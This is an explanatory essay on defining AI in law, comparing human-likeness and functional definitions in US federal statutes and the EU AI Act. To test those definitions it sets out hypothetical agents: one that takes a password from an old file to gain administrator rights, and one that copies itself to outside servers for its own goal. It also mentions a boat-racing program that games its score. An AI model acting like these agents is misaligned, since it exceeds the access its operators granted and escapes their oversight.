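# Human-likeness in AI law and testing, and the risks it may miss

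## Defining AI by its likeness to people, and the alternatives

A human-likeness definition identifies artificial intelligence (AI) by comparing it with human thought or behaviour. Such comparisons are common in laws, policies and tests. A 2018 United States statute covers, among other things, systems "designed to think or act like a human", and examiners often grade AI systems on exams written for people. The comparison comes easily because people know human intelligence far better than any other kind. However, a rule written for human-like machines could miss a harmful system that does not resemble a human thinker, though other kinds of definition also leave gaps.

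A law's definition of AI determines which systems the law covers, which lawyers call its material scope. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) draws six requirements for such definitions from EU and US legal principles and good legislative practice. A definition should not include cases that need no regulation (over-inclusiveness) or exclude cases that do (under-inclusiveness), and it should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. A definition that misses dangerous systems is under-inclusive, but the other requirements limit how far it can be broadened. For example, after New York City's council set up a task force on automated decision systems in 2017, one city agency objected that the task force's definition might cover formulas in spreadsheets. *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI* (O'Shaughnessy, 2022) recounts that by the end of its eighteen-month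 term, the task force had narrowed its goal to working out which systems should be subject to oversight at all.

LawAI, a research institute for law and AI, reviews 101 definitions in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*. It uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases where drafters pick a term as a proxy for what they want to control, but the two don't match. For example, the Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s prohibited placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a system that could position nuclear weapons in space without, strictly speaking, putting them in orbit. Likeness to people can be a similar proxy for whatever makes a machine powerful enough to need rules.

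### Thinking or acting, like people or ideally

The usual map of AI definitions comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Russell and Norvig looked at eight other textbooks and sorted their definitions by two choices. A definition can concern thinking or behaviour, and it can take as its standard either human beings or an ideal of correctness, which they call rationality. Krafft, Young and colleagues (2020), in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, give an example of each combination from the publications of governments, companies and institutes:

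| | Measured against people | Measured against an ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Deutsche Telekom: "The imitation of human intelligence processes by machines" | Google: "computer programming that learns and adapts" |
| Acting | Alan Turing Institute: making computers do what would require intelligence in a human | European Commission: systems that analyse their environment and act, with some autonomy, to achieve specific goals |

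The two human approaches require different evidence. Showing that a program thinks like a person requires a theory of how people think, so in the early 1960s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon compared the order and timing of their General Problem Solver's steps with those of people working on the same problems. A program's output is enough to show that it acts like a person, as in the imitation test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, even if the program follows hard-wired rules that no person uses.

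Under an ideal standard, a system that reaches its goals by effective means qualifies as AI even if, as Krafft and colleagues put it, it behaves "in unusual or unfamiliar ways". Most AI research has followed this standard. Krafft and colleagues cite a 2003 analysis by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney, who sorted 996 works cited in Russell and Norvig's textbook and placed 987 of them on the ideal side. The standard is harder to apply in law because no system always takes the best action. Schuett asks how often a system would have to do so before a court could call it rational.

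### Technique, capability and function

Legislators who want to avoid the human comparison have three main alternatives.

A technique-based definition lists methods. Schuett's example is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from reward signals how to increase its reward. Developers know whether their product uses the method, so the definition is easy to apply. But it also covers harmless game-playing programs, and the next dangerous system may not use today's methods.

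A capability-based definition classifies a system by what it can do, such as giving expert-level help with a weapon. This kind of definition lasts longer than one based on methods, but it can cover very different machines. Schuett observes that industrial robots and vending machines can both manipulate their physical surroundings.

A function-based definition defines AI by the role a system plays. The role may be very general, as in the definition of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which is based on producing outputs such as predictions or decisions. It may also be a role in people's lives. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a handbook for legislators, traces one family of definitions to the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2019 US bill that covers systems based on the decisions they make or support, whatever the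 technology. This definition needed no update when chatbots and image generators arrived, though drafters had to revise several others.

The labels vary between writers. O'Shaughnessy files the OECD wording under "capability-based", although it names a role and sets no level of ability. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) distinguishes between what a system can do and what its designers intend it to do. Under a capability definition, an AI assistant is a system that can perform administrative tasks for its user. Under a functional definition, it is one that ought to. An assistant too faulty to do the work fails the capability definition but still meets the functional one, as a malfunctioning assistant. The capability definition is better suited to an assistant that turns out to have a dangerous skill nobody intended, since a definition tied to intended function may never mention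 the skill.

Definitions based on human-likeness also have advantages. O'Shaughnessy argues that they adapt to technical change better than the alternatives and leave regulators free to consider a system's social setting as well as its technical traits. The OECD's 2019 definition, which does not rely on human-likeness, listed predictions, recommendations and decisions, and so arguably left out systems that generate text and pictures. A looser phrase about tasks that normally require human intelligence would have covered them. Vague wording makes a law harder to comply with, but it can help the law cover more systems.

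### Scope, trigger and test

A human comparison can enter a rule in three places, and the consequences differ.

A comparison to humans can appear in a law's scope, which determines the systems the law covers. None of the law's duties apply to a system outside that scope. If the comparison is one of several alternative criteria, however, it cannot exclude a system by itself, because a system that does not resemble a human may still meet another criterion.

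A law can also compare AI to people in its trigger, the event or level that brings duties into force. For example, it might require a developer to report an incident only if the AI did something that would be a crime if a person had done it. Such a law could define AI without mentioning people and still fail to cover an event that doesn't correspond to any crime.

Finally, the comparison with people can be part of the test used to measure whether a system has reached the level in question. LawAI's review notes doubts about whether exams designed for people, such as the bar exam, mean much when an AI system takes them. The system may pass without the competence that a pass would indicate in a person, or it may have a dangerous ability that the exam doesn't cover because no human candidate has ever needed to be tested for it.

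### What "non-humanlike" can mean

A non-humanlike risk is a danger from a system whose mechanism, profile of abilities or organisation has no close human counterpart. The term covers at least four situations.

- **An unfamiliar mechanism behind a familiar output.** A language model writes a letter that reads like a person's by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text.
- **Abilities off the human scale.** A face-recognition system compares one photograph with billions of others.
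- **A narrow system with no general intelligence.** A model proposes new protein sequences and can do nothing else.
- **Many copies acting as one.** Hundreds of instances of the same model divide a task among themselves and pool what they find.

Different comparisons miss different items on this list. The letter-writing model could fall outside a definition that requires human-like thinking but fits easily within one that requires only human-like behaviour. The protein model is the most likely to escape a rule about general, human-level intelligence. LawAI's review makes this point about terms that describe the form of an advanced system, such as "human-level AI". It argues that what matters for safety is the dangerous capability, even when it comes from a system that is not fully general or is itself "not human-like". A rule modelled on a single wrongdoer may not clearly cover the copies,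 which act as a group whose members each do a little.

Definitions written with groups of AI systems in mind can wrongly leave out single systems. *Mind The Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) surveyed eleven legal, policy and industry frameworks that bear on AI agents, which are systems that take actions through tools over many steps with limited human direction. It found that the European Data Protection Supervisor and a European Commission report both reserve the phrase "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents. A single agent with write access to a live database would not count as agentic AI under that usage, although it could do a lot of damage alone.

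### What policy documents and researchers say

Krafft and colleagues produced the best-known evidence on how often policy documents define AI by comparison with people. They surveyed AI researchers twice in 2019, recruiting mainly through professional and university mailing lists, and analysed answers from 98 people in the first survey and 86 in the second. They also examined 40 English-language documents from governments, companies and non-governmental organisations, taken from AlgorithmWatch's inventory of AI ethics guidelines. Fifteen of the 40 made recommendations about AI without defining it.

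The team then sorted the definitions by Russell and Norvig's scheme. Of the policy definitions, 57% emphasised a comparison with human thought or behaviour. In the first survey, 18 researchers wrote their own definitions, and 72% of these used the ideal standard instead. In the second survey, people chose among ready-made definitions, and 65% preferred one of the ideal type. As a cruder check, the team searched for the word "human", which appeared in 62% of the policy definitions and 28% of those the researchers wrote.

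The samples are small. The 72% is 13 people out of 18, which is compatible with a true share anywhere from about half to nearly nine in ten, and the policy figure is based on the 25 documents that had a definition. Sorting the definitions also took judgement, and two coders working separately on the researchers' definitions agreed at first on only 56% of them. The finding has firmer support from the second survey and from repeat surveys of 108 and 44 researchers, recruited through social media and colleagues. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019), the longer version of the paper, reports that the repeat surveys had similar results. The word count deserves less weight. The OECD definition of the time included the phrase "human-defined objectives", so a search for "human" would have flagged it as a comparison with people. It makes no such comparison, and Krafft and colleagues recommend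 it as a model.

The data are also seven years old, and many of the documents were guidelines with no legal force. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 80 official and policy documents along with the academic literature. They found that most definitions from regulators and standards bodies now trace back to a few sources, chiefly the OECD's work and Russell and Norvig's textbook. They did not repeat the count of human comparisons, but the OECD's influence suggests that binding law has moved towards defining AI by its function. Guidance on agents has moved less. Osmond and Jego say the most pervasive error in the texts they surveyed is attributing human faculties to AI, and they cite New South Wales government guidance, which describes agents that "perceive, plan, reason, decide, learn".

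They complain that such language leads regulators to examine a machine's supposed judgement when they should be checking its permissions and access controls. That may be so, provided the controls hold, but this complaint is about where duties fall. The New South Wales wording would still cover most agents now in use, since a mistaken picture of how a system works does not by itself exclude the system from the rule.

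Krafft and colleagues feared that policymakers who had humanoid machines in mind would overlook technology already in use. Their example was the automated licence plate reader, which 80% of the surveyed researchers considered AI at least to some extent, but which city employees in an earlier study had not classed as AI. Krafft and colleagues saw human-like AI as mostly hypothetical and a distraction from present discrimination and inequality. Their study therefore only weakly supports the claim that human comparisons hide future dangers. LawAI's warning about capabilities that are not human-like is much closer to that claim, but LawAI argues from the wording of terms and does not count systems that any law has missed.

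One can test whether a human comparison causes a particular gap in a law by replacing it with a neutral phrase and checking whether the dangerous system is still excluded. Two of Schuett's examples give different results. A law that defined AI by the Turing test would exclude self-driving cars because they do not converse, and removing the test would remove that obstacle. A law that defined AI as a system able to achieve its goals would exclude a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, but that definition contains no human comparison to remove. Some gaps in actual laws may likewise come from a numerical threshold, an exemption or a narrow list of harms rather than from a human comparison.

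## The US federal definitions of 2018 and 2020

US federal law has two general definitions of AI, and both remain in use. Congress enacted the older one in August 2018, in section 238(g) of the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act, that year's law on military policy and spending. It covers systems "designed to think or act like a human". The newer definition, from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, has no such phrase. Yet the 2020 definition seems to miss more dangerous AI agents than the 2018 one, the opposite of what we would expect if human comparisons made laws miss dangerous systems.

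### The five limbs of section 238(g)

Section 238(g) opens with the words "the term 'artificial intelligence' includes the following" and then gives five descriptions, or limbs.

| Limb | What it covers | Kind of criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Systems that work in "varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight", or that can learn from data | Capability |
| 2 | Systems for tasks that call for "human-like" abilities, from perception and planning to communication and physical action | Comparison with people |
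| 3 | Systems "designed to think or act like a human", with cognitive architectures and neural networks as examples | Comparison with people, plus two named techniques |
| 4 | Techniques, such as machine learning, "designed to approximate a cognitive task" | Technique |
| 5 | Systems "designed to act rationally", with goal-seeking software agents and robots as examples | Rational action |

Limbs 2 and 3 both compare AI with people, but limb 2 concerns the task and limb 3 the designer's aim. Limb 2 is hard to apply because once a machine does a task by its own methods, someone can argue that the task never required human-like thought. Cognitive architectures fit limb 3 because they are programs that follow theories of how the human mind works. Neural networks, another of its examples, fit badly. They learn by adjusting many internal settings to fit data. Brain cells inspired some of their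 early design, but engineers mostly build them to get good results, whether or not the method resembles human thought. On a literal reading of the examples, limb 3 even covers a neural network that proposes protein sequences.

The other limbs don't depend on likeness to people. Limb 1 mentions humans only as supervisors. Limb 4 names a technique, although the phrase "cognitive task" faintly suggests a comparison with human thinking. Limb 5 comes from the idea of a rational agent in Russell and Norvig's textbook, as Dalton notes in *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, a 2026 commentary on the definition.

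The five limbs are alternatives, so a system needs to fit only one of them. A system outside all five could still count as AI, because the definition introduces them with "includes", which American drafters normally use for an incomplete list.

One example is the automated licence plate reader, which worried Krafft and colleagues. A camera photographs passing cars, and software converts each plate into letters and numbers. Nobody designed it to think like a person, so limb 3 might not apply. But a reader trained on example photographs satisfies limb 1 because it can learn from data, and limb 4 because it uses machine learning. An older reader that compares each character with stored templates is a harder case, but it probably satisfies limb 1 because it copes with rain, darkness and odd angles without anyone supervising each reading.

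A route optimiser plans the order of delivery vans' stops, often by mathematical methods that no human dispatcher would use. Limb 5 fits it best, since its designers want it to find the cheapest route. The limb isn't confined to its examples of software agents and robots, so the optimiser doesn't need the perception, learning and communication used to describe them. If it replans around traffic without asking anyone, it meets limb 1 as well.

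If Congress deleted limbs 2 and 3, both systems would still be AI under the 2018 definition. The phrase "think or act like a human" can therefore only widen that definition.

Only half of a common criticism of definitions based on human-likeness applies to section 238(g). Weitzel's *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that policymakers want to regulate AI because it is powerful, and that likeness to people is a poor proxy for power. The proxy covers weak systems that seem human, such as the 1960s program ELIZA. ELIZA imitated a therapist by spotting keywords and following a page-and-a-half script, yet it convinced many users that it was intelligent. The proxy also misses powerful systems that don't seem human. To illustrate this, Weitzel imagines a songbird writing an intelligence test about navigation, which people would fail. Limb 3 of section 238(g) plainly covers ELIZA, but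 a powerful system unlike people can qualify under another limb.

The same point applies to Weitzel's survey of 100 AI policies and laws from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. Of the 68 texts that defined AI, 36 (53%) defined it as mimicking some human attribute, close to the 57% that Krafft and colleagues found in their smaller set of policy documents. But Weitzel counted the elements that appear in each definition, so a text that lists a human comparison as one of several alternatives would count the same as one that requires likeness to people. The figure therefore can't show how many laws exclude systems for being unlike humans.

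### A definition with no thresholds

The main criticism of section 238(g) is that it is too broad. Dalton argues that it could cover conventional automation and that limb 4 is especially vague, since basic statistical models and programs that follow fixed rules might also "approximate a cognitive task". This invites "AI washing", in which organisations label ordinary software as AI to win money or prestige. The text also does not say how much human oversight is "significant" or how closely a technique must approximate a cognitive task, and it sets no minimum for data or computing power. Most current AI systems meet several limbs, so officials may be unsure which one governs a borderline case.

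In the definition's defence, Congress wrote it to organise budgets and offices. The Department of Defense needed a common vocabulary for its military branches, agencies and contractors, and section 238 provided for a senior official to oversee AI across all of them. Dalton credits the definition with helping the department track its AI spending and set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2018. The department later reorganised the center as the Chief Digital and AI Office.

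A wide definition does little harm for those purposes. A statistical program that doesn't belong may end up in an inventory or in one official's portfolio. The same mistake does more harm if a legislature copies the definition into a law that requires testing or licences, and Dalton reports that such copying has caused problems. Courts have barely interpreted the text, so legislatures that copy it also get little guidance on borderline cases.

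The definition in section 238(g) is too broad to single out dangerous systems. A law can still use it to control severe risks, but needs a separate trigger, such as a level of capability, to distinguish an agent that can break into computer networks from a route optimiser.

### The 2020 definition

The 2020 definition is in the U.S. Code's definitions for the national AI initiative, at 15 U.S.C. 9401(3). Under this definition, AI means a machine-based system that can predict, recommend or decide things in ways that affect a real or virtual environment, "for a given set of human-defined objectives". Congress took most of this sentence from the OECD's 2019 definition. A further sentence describes how AI systems perceive environments, abstract those perceptions into models, and use the models to formulate options for information or action.

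Nathan Walker, a contributor to the handbook by Cavello and colleagues, praises Congress for removing the human analogies and naming no technique. Walker also thinks the definition covers chatbots and image generators, although it doesn't contain the word "generate", because they produce their output by prediction. The definition still uses "perceive", a word people normally use for animals and themselves, but it doesn't require a system to perceive as a person does.

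Dropping the comparison did not make the definition wider. The 2020 definition uses "means", which normally introduces a complete definition, while the 2018 one uses "includes", which introduces examples. The 2020 definition also joins its three steps with "and". The licence plate reader still qualifies easily, because it takes in an image, represents it in a model and predicts the characters. The route optimiser is a less certain case than before. It recommends routes for a purpose that people chose, but a simple one works from a map and a list of addresses that staff typed in, which may not count as perceiving an environment. If a court treated the three steps as requirements rather than a description, the optimiser could be AI under the 2018 definition but not under the 2020 one.

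### Who defines an agent's objectives?

The phrase "human-defined objectives" raises a more serious difficulty. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to cut its cloud-computing bill by a fifth. The agent sets itself the subgoal of finding idle servers. It needs administrator rights to shut them down, so it makes getting those rights another subgoal and takes a password from an old file. A person defined the original objective, but nobody chose the subgoal of getting administrator rights or knew about it.

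On a broad reading, the initial instruction is enough to make the objective human-defined, and everything after it is a means to that end. Margaret Mitchell, in the same handbook, gives an everyday example: a system told to make a sandwich may work out for itself that it should fetch and cut the bread, but a person still set the goal. The statute's wording also supports this reading because it covers a system that "can" produce outputs for human-defined objectives, and a system may keep that ability while it pursues something else. Weitzel's account of autonomy supports it too. A user who asks a computer for a picture of a dog sets the goal and leaves the program to adjust some two million pixels. If choosing the intermediate steps took a system outside the definition, the definition would cover hardly any software.

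Some evidence suggests that the executive branch read the phrase broadly. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which the U.S. Code reprints below the definition, adopted the 2020 wording. It also singled out AI models that could pose serious risks, including by "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight". Its drafters evidently thought that a model that could escape human control was still AI. President Donald Trump revoked the order in 2025, so it has no legal force, but it is still a clue to the phrase's meaning.

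On a narrow reading, "human-defined" means that people must have defined the objectives the system is actually pursuing. Weitzel reads it this way and considers the phrase a mistake, because a rogue system that pursued its own goals would fall outside the legal definition of AI, and so outside the rules meant to constrain it. Courts try to give every word of a statute some effect, and "human-defined" would exclude almost nothing if a human instruction at the very start always satisfied it. This gives the narrow reading some support.

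Two contributors to the handbook by Cavello and colleagues raise a milder form of the concern. Walker objects that developers increasingly design agents to set their own aims. Christine Custis, writing about the OECD text that Congress copied, points to Constitutional AI. In this training method from the AI company Anthropic, AI models guide the training of other models according to principles that people wrote. Custis suggests that such principles are at least one level more abstract than objectives, so the link between a person's words and the system's goal may be indirect.

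The broad reading is more convincing for the agent that cuts the cloud bill. It took the password to do what the company had asked, and the statute doesn't require a person to approve each step. The reading is less convincing if the agent abandons the bill and starts copying itself to outside servers for a purpose nobody gave it. The definition then covers the agent only because of the word "can". An agent that receives its goal from another agent falls between these cases, at least when a person gave the original instruction.

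Walker proposes changing the phrase to "direct or indirect human-defined objectives", which would cover agents that set subgoals and agents that instruct other agents, but would help less with an agent that abandons its task. Weitzel prefers the wording of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, which adapted the OECD definition but wrote only "a given set of objectives". That wording covers all three kinds of agent because it applies no matter who set the objectives.

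This possible gap comes from an assumption that people set the goals of machines, not from likeness to people. The 2018 definition covers the rogue agent more securely, even with all its human analogies. Limb 1 covers systems that work without significant human oversight, and limb 5 mentions an "intelligent software agent" that achieves goals, without restricting whose goals they are.

### Human comparisons outside the operative text

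Officials often keep explaining AI by comparing it to humans even after legislators remove that comparison from a definition. California's AB 2885, a 2024 law, defines AI as an engineered or machine-based system that can infer from its input how to generate outputs, "for explicit or implicit objectives". This defines AI by its function and doesn't mention human thought. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) analysed a bill to stop developers and users of AI from arguing in court, as a defence, that the AI had caused the harm autonomously. The committee's staff introduced AI as "the mimicking of human intelligence by artificial systems such as computers", then quoted the AB 2885 definition in the next sentence.

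The bill used the AB 2885 wording, so the analysis's sentence about mimicry did not limit which systems the bill covered. California courts consult committee analyses when a statute is ambiguous, and a judge unsure what it means for a machine to "infer" might conceivably look to this one. But the definition has no phrase about human intelligence for the sentence to explain, and the rest of the analysis weighs against a narrow reading. It describes AI systems that act in ways humans would not have considered, such as a program that learned to play a boat-racing video game and could score more points by circling a harbour, hitting other boats and catching fire, than by winning the race. The program imitated a human racer poorly, but it did have a human-defined objective, the score, which its designers had chosen badly.

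The federal government has since reintroduced a human comparison in its name for the technology. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump signed an order on September 29, 2026, to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. But order 14434 keeps the 2020 definition for its own purposes and leaves existing statutes and regulations unchanged, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). A licence plate reader therefore counts as "super intelligence" under the order.

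### Which definition applies in 2026

The two definitions now run in parallel through federal law and policy.

| Law or policy | Date | Definition of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Defence act, section 238 | August 2018 | Section 238(g) |
| National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act | Enacted January 2021 | 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) |
| Advancing American AI Act | 2022 | Section 238(g) |
| Executive Order 14110 (since revoked) | October 2023 | 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) |
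| Executive Order 14179 | January 2025 | 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) |
| Memorandum M-25-21, Office of Management and Budget | April 2025 | Section 238(g) |
| Executive Order 14409 | June 2026 | Neither |
| Executive Order 14434 | September 2026 | 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), under a new name |

Presidents have mostly preferred the 2020 definition. Walker counts six executive orders between 2023 and 2025 that use it, including Trump's Executive Order 14179 on American AI leadership (Federal Register, 2025), which adopts it by a one-line reference. Many bills in Congress use one definition or the other, and some use both.

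Civilian departments now also use the 2018 definition, which Congress wrote for defence planning, because Memorandum M-25-21 on federal agencies' use of AI refers to it. Walker calls this reference, and the one in the Advancing American AI Act, incorrect, because Congress meant the 2020 definition to unify federal practice. Using the 2020 definition throughout would help agencies that have to follow both, but its reference to human-defined objectives makes the 2018 wording the safer choice for AI agents that set their own goals.

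Both definitions may soon change. Trump's September order calls for a proposed statutory definition of "super intelligence". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft it, which put the deadline in late November. Only Congress can turn the draft into law.

Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) instructs federal officials to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and their developers may then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before wider release. The order contains no general definition of AI, but it supplies the threshold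 that section 238(g) lacks, and that threshold applies to a model however little it resembles a human hacker. But the public can't see the threshold, and a model that is dangerous only in biology would not reach it.

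## The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, entered into force in August 2024. Its definition of an AI system, in Article 3(1), requires that the system "infers" from its input how to generate outputs, and does not mention human thought or behaviour. This function-based definition covers AI agents more clearly than the 2020 US definition does. But the Act's strictest duties apply to far fewer systems than the definition covers, because they depend on a list of uses and on an assessment before sale.

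### From a list of techniques to inference

The European Commission's first draft, in 2021, defined AI by technique. Software counted as AI if its developers had used at least one method from an annex and it could generate outputs for "human-defined objectives". Christofides, in *The EU wants to regulate statistics*, quotes the annex's three groups of methods:

- machine learning, including deep learning
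- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists
- "Statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods"

The complaint in Christofides's title is about the last group. Statisticians used many of these methods long before anyone called them AI, so an ordinary polling model could have legally counted as an AI system. The annex, like any list of techniques, could also miss new methods until the Commission updated it.

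The final Act dropped the annex and followed the OECD, which was revising its 2019 definition while the EU negotiated. OECD member countries approved the new version in November 2023 (OECD, 2024). One of the OECD's published reasons for the changes was to align with rules that the EU and Japan were preparing.

| Part of the definition | 2019 | 2023 | The OECD's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" | Developers do not program every objective directly |
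| Input | Not mentioned | The system "infers, from the input it receives" | Rules and data matter, whether people or machines supply them |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Adds "content" | To make clear that generative AI is included |
| Environments | "real or virtual" | "physical or virtual" | Virtual environments are real too |
| Change after release | Not mentioned | Systems vary in "adaptiveness after deployment" | Some systems, such as voice recognition, keep adjusting to their users |

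The change to objectives matters most for agents. An objective is explicit when a developer programs it into the system, and implicit when it follows from rules that a person set or when the system can learn new objectives. The OECD gives the example of a self-driving car that is programmed to obey traffic rules and so has the implicit objective of protecting lives, although it does not "know" this. A language model like ChatGPT acquires its objectives partly by imitating human text and partly from training on people's feedback. US law still refers to human-defined objectives.

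### The elements of Article 3(1)

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide Article 3(1) into seven elements. The Commission published the guidelines in February 2025 and formally adopted them that July.

Most elements of the definition exclude very little. The system must be machine-based, which covers quantum computers and "biological or organic systems", provided they can compute. It must have some autonomy, which Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". A program that turns typed input into an output nobody specified exactly has enough autonomy to qualify. The system "may" adapt after deployment but doesn't have to. It must have an explicit or implicit objective. Its outputs can be predictions, content, recommendations or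 decisions, and they must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment.

The remaining element, inference, separates AI from other software. The Commission reads the word more widely than its ordinary sense of working out a result from an input, and includes how developers build the system. Recital 12 lists the techniques that make inference possible as machine learning, in which software learns a model from data, and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, in which it draws conclusions from knowledge that experts have encoded. Two of the three groups of techniques in the 2021 annex are therefore now used to explain "infers", while the third, statistical approaches, is left out.

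The definition does not require a system to infer the way a person would. One of the Commission's examples is software that groups chemical compounds by similarity to predict new treatments. In its guidelines, the Commission does compare AI with people, describing AI decisions as automating processes "traditionally handled by human judgement". But decisions are only one of four kinds of output, so this comparison does not exclude any system from the definition.

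### Software outside the definition

Recital 12 keeps out systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The Commission describes four kinds of software that may fall outside the definition:

- **Aids to mathematical optimisation.** A machine-learning model speeds up a weather simulation by approximating how clouds behave.
- **Basic data processing.** A database finds every customer who bought a product last month, or a dashboard charts sales by region.
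- **Classical heuristics.** A chess program picks moves with a search procedure and a scoring formula.
- **Simple prediction.** A program forecasts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

In its guidelines, the Commission accepts that some of the systems it excludes from the definition can infer "in a narrow manner", and it excludes them on other grounds. It treats many years of established use as a sign that a system does only basic data processing, and it excludes simple predictors because of their limited performance. Article 3(1) mentions neither age nor performance. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice of the European Union could reject these grounds.

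The delivery-route optimiser, which US law covered in 2018 but perhaps not in 2020, also has an uncertain status under the EU AI Act. The Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that enable inference, but excludes systems that speed up well-established optimisation, so an authority could justify either including or excluding the optimiser.

### A chess program and a diagnostic system

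Two of the Commission's examples show how fine the line can be. Neither learns from data.

The chess program uses the minimax method. It searches several moves ahead, scores the resulting positions with a formula its programmers wrote, and plays the move that leads to the best score if the opponent always chooses the reply that is worst for the program. The other example is an early expert system for medical diagnosis. Its developers encoded the knowledge of many doctors as rules, and the system combines the relevant ones to reach a conclusion from a patient's symptoms.

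| Element | Minimax chess program | Early diagnostic expert system |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy | Yes: nobody picks its moves | Yes: it reaches a diagnosis by itself |
| Adaptiveness | No, but optional | No, but optional |
| Objective | Reach a high-scoring position | Find the illness that fits the symptoms |
| Inference | No: it applies predefined rules | Yes: it reasons from encoded knowledge |
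| Output | A decision | A prediction or recommendation |
| Influence | Changes the game | Can change a patient's treatment |
| Result | Not an AI system | AI system |

The systems differ only on inference, and the difference is hard to state. People wrote the rules of both, and both reach conclusions that nobody wrote down in advance. Elsewhere in the guidelines, the Commission mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems", so readers cannot assume that other programs like the diagnostic one count as AI systems. The definition is therefore weak on precision, one of Schuett's requirements for a legal definition.

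A human-likeness definition would probably include the chess program, since people long regarded good chess as a mark of intelligence. The EU definition excludes it even if it beats every human player. Excluding a chess program does little harm, but the same definition can exclude software that makes decisions about people.

### How narrow should the definition be?

Joanna Bryson, professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, raised this problem in March 2022, while the European Parliament was discussing the draft. In *Wired*, Bryson opposed calls to restrict the definition of AI to "complex" machine learning or other reasoning "ordinarily understood" to be intelligent. The Hertie School's *Joanna Bryson comments on potential implications of AI definition* summarises Bryson's argument that such a restriction could leave systems without oversight.

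Suppose an employer gives each job applicant ten points for a degree, subtracts five for every year out of work, and automatically rejects anyone who scores below thirty. People wrote all the rules, so the program is probably basic data processing, which falls outside the Act's definition of an AI system. A competitor trains a model on past hiring decisions and ends up with much the same weights. Only the competitor would then have an AI system, although both employers reject the same applicants for the same reasons. An employer could therefore avoid the Act by using the points table instead of a trained model.

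A more serious doubt is whether the definition covers credit scoring. Lenders often use logistic regression, a statistical method that learns from past loans how strongly each fact about a borrower predicts default. The Commission mentions linear and logistic regression in its passage on optimisation, but does not make clear whether it excludes all such models or only those that speed up other calculations. If it excludes them all, a lender's model could fall outside the Act, even though the Act classes assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use.

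There is also a case for a narrower definition. Apolitical's *Defining artificial intelligence for regulation* and Schuett both warn against laws that cover too much, as the 2021 annex arguably did. Bryson warned that excessive breadth might push companies and governments towards "the second-best system". An applicant or a court can read a points table and challenge it directly, while a learned model may need the testing and documentation that the Act requires. EU data protection law already restricts some fully automated decisions, whatever software makes them.

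Bryson's objection is nevertheless the stronger one, because a wider definition would burden few harmless programs. The Commission acknowledges that the "vast majority" of AI systems face no requirements under the Act. A wider definition would mainly extend requirements to organisations that use simple software for hiring, lending or other listed purposes, where mistakes can do serious harm. Those requirements could still be a considerable burden for a small employer that uses a spreadsheet for hiring.

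Article 3(1) contains no test of whether people would ordinarily consider a system intelligent. Such a test would have indirectly brought a human comparison into the Act. The points table falls outside the definition because people wrote every rule in it, regardless of whether it thinks like them.

### Agents under the definition

The Act has no legal category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer from its AI Act Service Desk, explains that an agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model, which can do a wide range of tasks, and an interface, and that together these normally make it an AI system. The Commission concludes that the existing definitions "are sufficient to cover AI agents", though it describes its regulatory thinking as "only preliminary".

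In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion by comparing agents with the text of Article 3(1). The phrase "varying levels of autonomy" covers agents that ask for confirmation at every step, agents that never ask, and those in between. An agent's memory and its responses to feedback count as adaptiveness. When it sends emails or edits databases, it influences a virtual environment.

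The wording also covers agents that acquire their own goals. The Commission explains that implicit objectives can arise from a system's interaction with its environment and can be deduced from its behaviour. The agent that abandons its work on a cloud-computing bill and copies itself to outside servers is still an AI system under Article 3(1), regardless of who chose the new goal, whereas its status under the US definition of 2020 is doubtful. Nannini and colleagues place a system that changes its own goals without external control in "the domain of science fiction", but the definition would cover one if it existed.

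### Duties that depend on a list of uses

Meeting the definition in Article 3(1) has limited consequences. The Act bans some practices for any AI system and sets transparency rules for some systems. Only high-risk systems must meet the demanding requirements, which include risk management, data governance, technical documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an independent safety assessment under the EU laws in Annex I. It can also qualify through its use. Annex III lists uses in eight areas:

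- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, including credit
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

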